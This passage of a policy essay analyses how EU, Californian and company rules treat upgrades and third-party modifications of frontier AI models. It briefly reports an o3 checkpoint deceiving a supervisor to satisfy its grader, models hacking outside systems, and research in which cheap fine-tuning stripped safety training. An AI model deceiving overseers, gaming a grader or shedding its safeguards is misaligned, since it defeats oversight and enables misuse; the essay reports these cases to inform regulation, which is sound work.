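The comparison with AI has limits. The baseline for a medical device is a version that the FDA reviewed before sale. AI developers mostly assess their own models, and a fixed baseline is only as reliable as the assessment behind it. Device makers can also better predict what a new part will do, while further training can change a model in unintended ways.

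### Updates under the EU's code

Signatories of the Code of Practice must update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. Further post-training, new tools or more computation for inference could undermine that justification, as could a serious incident involving a similar model or new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

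This rule deals with drift fairly well because the developer compares the upgrade with an argument, not with an earlier version. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. Suppose Larch's developer reports a score of 50% on the hacking test and writes that its argument holds for scores up to 65%. Larch scores about 63% after the third upgrade and about 68% after the fourth, so the fourth exceeds the stated limit even though it is only a small step from the third.

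When a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before customers get the change. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If an upgrade affects only the model's hacking ability, for example, the developer may not need to repeat its biology trials. The developer can also take up to 15 business days to send the updated report, on the same terms the code sets for a first report.

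The weak point is that the developer decides whether its own justification still holds. The AI Office receives the updates but isn't automatically told about upgrades that the developer judged too small to need an update. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and provide that information on request, so the AI Office could ask why a report had stayed the same through five releases.

Each Model Report must also describe the techniques the developer intends to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This description resembles the plans device makers submit to the FDA, except that the AI Office doesn't approve the changes.

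### The six-month rule

As a backstop for gradual change, the code requires signatories to send an updated report, based on a full risk assessment, at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. If Larch's five upgrades came out six weeks apart, the update would be due between the fourth and the fifth, when the total gain was 36%.

The developer can skip this update in three situations:

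- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

The second exception could be a problem for a model with frequent upgrades. Larch's fifth upgrade arrives four weeks after the six-month deadline, so its developer might claim that a more capable model is on the way. If the developer released an upgrade every four weeks, it could make this claim at every deadline.

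A developer shouldn't be able to avoid the six-month update by calling its upgrade a new model, because under the Commission's lifecycle rule an upgrade is still the same model. If the developer insists that the upgrade is a different model, it has to complete a full assessment and a Model Report before placing that model on the market. It can't sensibly switch between the two descriptions to avoid both obligations. But the code allows "model" to mean a single version where the context requires it, so a clearer exception would help.

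OpenAI's public version of the six-month rule is looser than the code's. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The code's exception omits "materially" and also requires the model's tendencies and access to tools to be unchanged. A model with several small changes therefore needs an updated report under the code but may not need one under OpenAI's wording.

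OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. The code requires lighter tests at suitable points. OpenAI describes its framework as a public summary of a fuller document, so the company's internal rules may be closer to the code.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer often releases a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, such as a smaller and cheaper version. The code allows lighter treatment for these models. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet these conditions:

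1. The reference model has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or else it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025.
2. The developer knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The reference model can come from another company, but the developer then needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights.

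The developer next compares the new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference, for example in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability if it brings no material increase in risk.

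If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterward, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The AI Office still gets the report, which must justify the comparison. A model can qualify for one risk and not for another, so a cheaper version of Larch might need outside tests of its hacking skills but not of its biology skills.

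The first condition limits how far a system can drift through small upgrades without a new assessment. Suppose Larch's first 8% upgrade qualifies because the gain is minor, and the developer skips the outside evaluation. That version probably can't serve as the reference for the second upgrade, since it hasn't been through the full process. The developer has to keep comparing with the version it fully assessed, and by the fifth upgrade the total gain would be 47%, which would be hard to call minor.

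The developer's safety margin must also be wide enough to allow for measurement error, which is difficult when a test has only 200 tasks. Two scores on such a test typically differ by 5 points through chance alone. Reducing that difference to 1 point would take about 5,000 tasks, which is possible for automated benchmarks but not for expert trials.

Letting developers use an older model as the reference is more generous. A model that was on the market before the code came out can qualify without a full assessment under the code, so a developer could compare a new model with one that nobody has tested to the code's standards. The third condition gives some protection, but it rules out only models that the developer already has reason to distrust.

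If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because of an incident, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Customers can use the newer model throughout that time unless the developer concludes that the model's risks are unacceptable.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests

Anthropic must produce a separate risk analysis only for a release "significantly more capable" than the models it has already publicly analysed, and a system card can count as a public analysis. The baseline for comparison may therefore rise with every release, even if the card for a small upgrade contains little more than a comparison with the previous version. A series of small upgrades, such as five of 8% each, might never trigger the separate analysis, even if their combined effect is significant.

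Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are a backstop because they must cover every public model. The company's older fourfold rule guarded better against small upgrades adding up without a new assessment, because it always measured change from the last fully tested model.

Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline more recently. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The disadvantage is that after a year or two, nearly every new model will exceed the baseline, so the rule will require a report for nearly every release.

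OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework relies mainly on fixed capability thresholds. It applies to an updated model that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Because a fixed threshold doesn't move as a model improves, a series of small upgrades will eventually reach it. But OpenAI has to test an update to learn whether the increase was larger than expected, and a team that expects a small gain has little reason to test thoroughly.

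For a modest upgrade, a developer can add to an existing system card instead of writing a new one. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.1, publishing an addendum with updated results from its baseline safety tests. OpenAI had recently added tests of how the model responds to signs of psychosis, mania or emotional dependence, so an upgrade can go through checks that the original model never had.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that runs light tests after each phase of post-training, at each doubling of effective compute and before giving the model new tools. The developer carries out a full assessment when the model's abilities, tendencies, configuration or access change materially. METR based the document mainly on the EU's code and doesn't present it as its own recommendation. Still, the arrangement has a clear advantage because the developer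 gets a fresh measurement after every upgrade and can add up the changes.

| Rule | What the developer compares the upgrade with | Would five 8% upgrades trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whatever its own framework specifies | Depends on the framework |
| EU code, report updates | The argument in its latest Model Report | Yes, once they undermine the argument |
| EU code, lighter treatment | A fully assessed model or one older than the code | The later upgrades should no longer qualify |
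| Anthropic's version 3.4 | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Perhaps not, but the next Risk Report must cover them |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Capability thresholds | Yes, if they might reach a new threshold |
| FDA guidance on devices | The version the FDA last cleared | Yes, if the total change could significantly affect safety |

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, before any of these legal duties applied, and published no system card for it. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The model outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

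Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, from the following month, quotes OpenAI's fuller defence that GPT-4.1 "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model". OpenAI's head of safety systems accepted that the safety considerations were substantial but said they differed from those for frontier models. TechCrunch also reports that OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often, so the criticism led to some additional disclosure.

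Outside testing suggested that OpenAI should have looked more closely. SplxAI, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models. One company's test doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, but it shows why a lack of new abilities isn't enough reason to skip an assessment, since an upgrade can become easier to misuse while its abilities stay roughly the same.

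OpenAI's argument would have had mixed success under today's rules. California defines a "frontier model" by its training compute, so a developer can't avoid a transparency report by pointing to a stronger model in its range. If training GPT-4.1 had taken more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to publish one for it as a new or substantially modified model.

In the EU, a developer could use a similar argument to seek lighter treatment, which can excuse it from publishing a summary. But OpenAI would still have had to send the AI Office a report, and a known weakness in the safeguards could have disqualified the model from lighter treatment.

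### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a promise

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, although its version number suggests a modest step. The resulting dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI owed once an upgrade had crossed a threshold.

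*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not following its own framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at the High level in cybersecurity, in case a model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

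OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

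Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

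The critics seem to have the better argument about timing. If a promise is unclear, a company should clarify it before it has to apply the promise to a model, not in the document that reports the model's results. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks. OpenAI could say it had only explained what its framework already meant, but a developer could present almost any change that way.

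The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also covers statements about compliance, but it doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. A sincere misreading could therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public, but OpenAI could still be liable for the missing safeguards.

In February, the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars. A ruling would have helped settle how strictly developers must interpret their own promises, including their tests for what counts as a substantial modification.

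When OpenAI adopted the Frontier Governance Framework that May, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The newer document commits OpenAI to safeguards appropriate to each model's risks, but doesn't specify which ones the High level requires. This probably makes a similar allegation harder to prove in future.

### Upgrades to older models in the EU

A developer's duties for an upgrade in the EU can also depend on when the original model reached the market. If a general-purpose model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Article 111 of the AI Act gives its provider until 2 August 2027 to comply. For models that reached the market later, the duties apply from the start.

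This delay has an odd effect when combined with the Commission's lifecycle rule, which treats an upgrade built on the same pre-training run as the same model. Suppose Larch first went on sale in Europe in June 2025 and its developer releases a major upgrade in December 2026. If the upgrade counts as the same model, it keeps the old model's deadline, but a rival that sold a newly pre-trained model of equal ability on the same day would have to comply immediately.

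The wording favors the developer, because the delay applies to the model and the Commission has defined "model" broadly. Providers would also have reason to complain if the Commission treated an upgrade as the same model only when doing so added duties.

The purpose of the delay suggests that it should not postpone the assessment of an upgrade. Providers needed extra time because they had built their older models before the rules applied and might have to reconstruct records of the training. A developer that trains an upgrade in late 2026 can document and test the new work as it goes. The Commission's broad definition is also meant to keep providers responsible for a model from one stage to the next, and using it to postpone assessments would defeat that aim. A sensible compromise would give the provider until August 2027 to complete the records of the original training, but require it to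 assess the upgrade's risks before release.

On the literal reading, a developer has a reason to keep building on an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one. Commercial pressure to train better models probably matters far more, and the advantage of using an old run disappears in less than eight months. Until then, outsiders often won't be able to tell which deadline applies, because developers seldom disclose which pre-training run an upgrade came from. California has no similar delay for older models, so a substantially modified version needs a report there regardless of when the original went on sale.

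## When does someone else's modification create a newly regulated model?

In the EU, Larch remains the same model however often its own developer retrains it. If another company retrains Larch, the European Commission calls that company a downstream modifier. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

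### The one-third rule

That test is hard to apply, so the European Commission's guidelines add a compute threshold. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it indicates a significant change. Training Larch up to its first release took 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying the released version is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the modifier uses a third of a legal threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't.

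The table shows what these amounts mean for Larch, using the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token and the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. The last row is a small fine-tuning job with 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each.

| Modification of Larch | Compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the one-third line | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10.8 trillion | $29 million |
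| At the fallback line | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion | $3.7 million |
| Small fine-tuning job | 2.4 × 10^19 | 10 million | $27 |

The fallback is strict on modifiers who lack information. A company that further trains Larch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP adds only 6% to Larch's training compute, far below the one-third threshold. But if Larch's developer keeps its compute figures secret and the company can't estimate them, the same work makes the company a provider. The original developer can therefore shift duties onto its customers by withholding its figures.

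It isn't clear how firm the one-third compute threshold is. The guidelines treat it only as an indication of a significant change, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* concludes that the broader test of significant change prevails. On that reading, a modifier below the threshold could still become a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company could reasonably rely on that answer, although neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding.

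The rule also depends on who counts as the modifier. Many customers fine-tune a model through its developer's API and never hold the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission treats Larch's developer as the modifier, the fine-tuned version still counts as Larch, and the developer's existing duties cover it.

### What a new provider has to do

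Modifying an ordinary general-purpose model brings fairly light duties. The new provider must document its changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. A company outside the EU may also need to appoint a representative there.

A modifier that crosses the line with a systemic-risk model takes on much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the obligations of a systemic-risk provider. The FAQ gives the impression that a modifier only has to document its own work, and a company retraining Larch would make a serious mistake if it relied on that.

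Modifiers also don't get the extra time that the Act gives providers of older models. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reads the rules as applying to anyone who significantly changes such a model from 2 August 2025 onward. If Larch had gone on sale before that date, an outside company that gave it a major upgrade in 2026 would have duties immediately, while Larch's developer could argue that it had until August 2027.

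A company below the line may still have duties for the product it builds. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can become high-risk when someone puts it to a new use. Most of the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). These duties deal with harm in particular settings such as hiring, so they would do little about a version of Larch that helps people make weapons.

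### The April 2025 draft

The final rule differs from the AI Office's first proposal. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) suggested fixed thresholds that applied to original developers as well as to outsiders who modified their models.

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the line for modifying a systemic-risk model? | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 if unknown |
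| Where is it for other general-purpose models? | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original's compute, or 3.3 × 10^22 if unknown |
| Does it apply to the original developer? | Yes | No |
| What if the modification takes the total past 10^25? | The modifier takes on systemic-risk duties if it can be expected to know the original's compute | No separate rule |

Under the draft, Larch's 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP upgrade would have counted as a distinct model, regardless of who trained it, and its developer would have needed separate documentation and a separate risk assessment. The final guidelines treat the upgrade as the same model, so the developer does not need separate documentation but must continue to assess risk.

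Dropping the last rule in the table seems to have opened a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company added only 22%, so the one-third rule doesn't make it a provider, and the first company's own model never crossed the threshold. The AI Office had included the dropped rule because nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model or find that the change was significant, but it would have to learn about the model first.

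### California's unanswered question

California's SB 53 counts both the compute from the original training run and the compute a developer uses for later changes to "a preceding foundation model". It doesn't specify whether that earlier model must be the developer's own.

Suppose a company spends $27 fine-tuning the upgraded Larch, which has already used 1.13 × 10^26 operations. The resulting model is above California's threshold if the count includes the compute used by Larch's developer. On a broad reading of the law, the company has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. On a narrow reading, the company isn't a frontier developer, because the law's definition refers to someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and the company itself used very little.

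The narrow reading fits the wording better and avoids an absurd burden, but it leaves another case uncovered. If an outside company adds 3 × 10^25 operations to the first release of Larch, the total passes 10^26 even though neither company has used that much on its own, so it is possible that neither is a frontier developer.

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, was even vaguer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the order didn't specify how fine-tuning should count toward its threshold.

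SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set a clearer rule. Anyone whose fine-tuning crossed a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning below that threshold would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

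This left someone responsible whether or not a modification created a newly regulated model. It also placed a heavy duty on developers that publish their weights, because they can't control the copies.

### Small changes with large effects

The one-third rule assumes that the amount of training roughly indicates how much a model has changed, but a small amount of training can undo a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed models' safety training while largely preserving their abilities. One team covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

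Modifiers can also add ability with little compute. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues measured typically needed extra training of less than 1% of the original compute, far below the EU's threshold of one third.

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well current hosted models resist such changes. Williams and colleagues also found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, perhaps because it's hard to prove that the modification was to blame. But the experiments do show that compute is a poor measure of this kind of change. The Commission's legal test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk. Removing Larch's safeguards could do that with training that uses about a millionth of the compute in the Commission's indicator.

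A company can give Larch new tools, or software that lets it work through long tasks, without any training, and so without using any modification compute. The company may not have modified the model in the legal sense either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission's guidelines never clearly define an AI model, which leaves doubt about whether the rules cover some modified models.

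### The case for a high line

The Commission recognises that few modifiers will meet its threshold today. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and wants to limit the burden on companies that make minor changes. This burden is a serious concern because there are so many of these companies. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could usefully read a risk assessment from each of them, and most are adapting a model for tasks such as customer service.

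The Commission also has a reason for making the line relative. With the same formula for both amounts of compute, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × P × D_mod) / (6 × P × D_orig) = D_mod / D_orig

Here D_mod and D_orig are the numbers of tokens used for the modification and the original training. For a simple dense model, the modification therefore exceeds the threshold if the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. With a fixed compute threshold, modifying a large model would take far fewer tokens to exceed it, since each token takes more compute.

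Applying the same rule to models of all sizes has an awkward result, however. A company modifying a model trained with 10^23 FLOP crosses the threshold after spending about $37,000 on chips. Another company could spend $25 million modifying Larch without crossing it, although Larch is far more likely to be dangerous. The first company's duties would be light, but the second would have none as a model provider.

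The best defence of the high threshold is that the original developer should already have anticipated smaller modifications. The Commission justifies putting systemic-risk duties on those who make large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effects, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Larch's developer should then assume that someone will try to remove the model's safeguards, and test what it can do without them. This division of labour is sensible while the developer hosts the model and can block harmful fine-tuning. If it publishes the weights, it has to do all of this before release, and nobody has to test the modified versions that people actually use.

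### Measuring the change itself

Instead of using compute, a regulator could measure how differently the modified model behaves. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explored this approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They conclude that no objective point marks when an altered model becomes a new one, so choosing a threshold is a matter of policy. They also know of no technique that lets a provider predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, which is a problem for any rule based on compute.

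Their preferred method scores both models on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + …

One rule adds up the differences between the original and modified models' scores on each capability and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3, one company raises Larch's score on one capability by 2 points, and another company raises its score on a second capability by 2. Neither change reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 4 does. A rule that used only the largest difference would give 2, which is below the threshold. Adding the differences therefore helps to catch a series of modifications, as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones.

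The method would miss the removal of a model's refusals, which takes few resources and causes the most concern, because this may leave the model's capability scores almost the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also score a model's tendencies, but leave this for future work. They describe a second method that compares the two models' answers question by question. It can detect narrower changes, but only if the questions cover the right subject, so a regulator worried about safeguards would need to include dangerous requests in its tests.

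### Several modifiers in a row

Several developers often modify the same open model in turn. Suppose three companies do this with the released Larch, and each adds 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP to the version it receives.

| Company | Compute added, as a share of the version it received | Total added so far, as a share of the released Larch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 26% |
| Second | 20% | 51% |
| Third | 17% | 77% |

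The guidelines don't define "the original model" for the second and third companies. Nobody becomes a provider if it means the version each company received, or if it means Larch but each company counts only its own compute. The second company crosses the threshold only if the Commission adds together the compute from each stage.

As with a developer's own upgrades, small steps compound if each version is compared only with the one before. If three companies in turn each add just under a third to the compute used so far, they multiply the total by nearly (4/3)^3, or about 2.4. Together, the three companies have used more compute than Larch's developer did, but none of them has any duties as a model provider.

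A single company could try the same thing by splitting its work among subsidiaries or into separate rounds. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar tactic under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, in which a company might avoid fine-tuning a model and steer it with prompts instead, so that the company can deny having made a substantial modification.

None of the companies is ideally placed to bear the duty. Larch's developer knows the base model best but can't predict that strangers will train it 77% more. The third company sells the final product and can test it, but may know little about the earlier changes. Williams and colleagues call this "distributed responsibility", and expect rules to be necessary for original developers and possibly for some modifiers. In a chain like this, the duty fits best with whichever company takes the total added compute past a third, because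 it can still test the model before passing it on. Here that is the second company, which would need to know how much compute the first had used.

California seems to add up the operations every company has used to train a model, but this doesn't settle which company is responsible. The second company takes Larch from 9.8 × 10^25 to 1.18 × 10^26 operations, past the state's threshold of 10^26, though the operations it adds are only a fifth of the threshold.

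For now, companies have to settle much of this among themselves. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends using contracts to deal with the uncertainty. A contract could require each company to pass on its compute figures and test results, which would also help if a regulator asked for them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Contracts work less well for open weights, because the developer may never find out who has modified its model.

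## At which stage should obligations attach?

Today's rules tie most duties to one event, such as the first outside customer or the developer's own finding that a model is dangerous, and developers have a lot of control over when those events happen. Some reform proposals would require a government to approve a training run before it starts. Others would apply obligations only once a model produces a dangerous test result, is used inside the company, or is released. A few would regulate the developer as a whole instead of any particular model.

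The duties don't all need the same trigger, because they differ in cost and in how much harm a delay can do. A notice costs little, even before training begins. Security is expensive, but it must be in place before a theft to be of any use. Publication can usually wait until release. Test results are the most difficult trigger, because a developer whose duties start only when it finds a danger may have an incentive not to look for one.

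### Approval before training

Some proposals would stop dangerous training runs before they begin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that countries postpone superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades, and includes draft treaty text. The reasoning is that the possible loss is so large that even a 10% chance of human extinction would give governments a reason to act.

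*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a milder system, in which governments authorise developers to train potentially risky models only if the developers accept oversight. Access to the newest chips could depend on joining the system. The main argument for acting so early is that a model can do harm or be stolen before any later check. Early approval also comes before the developer has spent its money. By the end of pre-training, Larch's developer has spent about $54 million on chips and will be reluctant to discard the model.

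But an official who read the plan for Larch would learn its size, data and budget, and very little about what it could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this gap used to matter less. When most progress came from bigger pre-training runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity, and use past trends to roughly forecast what each run would produce. Both kinds of information become less useful as developers get more of their gains from later training and longer reasoning.

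Enforcement is another obstacle. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate domestic use of AI, but argues that limits on frontier development face a verification problem unlike those of earlier agreements on technology with both civilian and military uses.

These objections apply much more to requiring approval than to requiring notice. To approve Larch's run, an official has to judge whether a model that doesn't exist yet will be safe, while an official who receives a notice only has to know whom to question later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate compute before they build a model and that data-center operators may be able to verify it, though it advises against using compute alone.

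### One permission to build and another to run

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would regulate AI at several stages. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would first pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils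 bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The United States splits approval for nuclear power in a similar way. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. Regulators can grant the permit on a preliminary design and settle the remaining safety questions later. The Supreme Court upheld this practice in 1961, in a case about a reactor near Detroit. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. In 1989, regulators added a combined license, which settles most questions before construction. The company must then show that the finished plant matches the approved design.

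This history supports having regulators make two decisions about an AI project, one early and one late. A regulator could reject a badly secured project before the developer had invested money in it, and still examine the finished model. But the comparison fails in some important ways.

Regulators can grant a combined license for a reactor because engineers can work out from its design how the plant should behave, but nobody can work out a model's behavior from its training plan. Staff or thieves can also run a half-trained model, whereas a half-built reactor produces no power, so a model has no clear moment when building ends and operation begins. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer could use a model internally for months between the plan and the final approval.

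An operating license covers one nuclear plant at one site, and someone who stole the blueprints would still have to build the reactor. Stealing Larch's weights would be enough to obtain the model itself. At two bytes per weight, they take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Models also change much faster than reactors. American reactor operators can make some changes without asking permission, as long as they don't raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. An AI company may adjust its filters, tools and instructions every day. A permit to operate a model would have to define a range of allowed changes, and someone would have to measure their combined effect against a fixed baseline.

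### Outlawing precursor traits

The bill would also ban superintelligence outright, which it defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of their proposal, included any system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording could extend the ban to a checkpoint that needed only a little more post-training.

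A ban that waited for superintelligence might come too late, so the bill also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify the system's own functions.

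Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes internal use.

The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the ban would outlaw today's models. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which said current models can automate research to build smarter AI, and can get around restrictions and hack into computers. The ban lists both traits. Reason accepts that people could argue about the words "greatly accelerate". METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research, and some might not call that great. But the ban also covers a system that can "automate" research, regardless of the speed-up.

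Existing test results support the objection. The late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems. A prosecutor could reasonably describe these as capacities to deceive and hack.

If a chatbot that can deceive its user is a precursor system, it's hard to see which capable general-purpose models would stay legal. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop current development, since Sanders compares the industry to a driver racing toward a cliff who has to brake. But Casar has also said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs.

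The idea of banning precursors is sounder than this list. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a law defined by a final catastrophe can't work, because it has to apply before the harm. It recommends banning concrete earlier states with clear thresholds, and credits the success of nuclear treaties to this approach. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but they have no instrument for measuring whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

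Legislators could replace each trait with a measured level and a graded response. Anthropic's definition of automated research at least contains a number, the factor of five within which a model's cost must fall. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger weaker versions of the same safeguards. A graded rule might appeal to people who share the sponsors' worries but oppose a permanent ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the permanent ban but supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

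The ban could also discourage testing. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and the penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations. A developer that tested a checkpoint and found one of the traits would have written evidence that it possessed an illegal system. The sponsors mention supervised removal of dangerous capabilities in their summary, which suggests that they want developers to have a chance to fix a model. A protected period for developers who promptly report what they find would make that chance clearer.

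### Duties that begin with a finding

Companies' own frameworks have long attached duties to test results, and others want the law to do the same. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by the capabilities that create the relevant risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead uses general performance, counting models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Unlike a compute threshold, either approach could cover a small distilled model and leave out a large but mediocre one.

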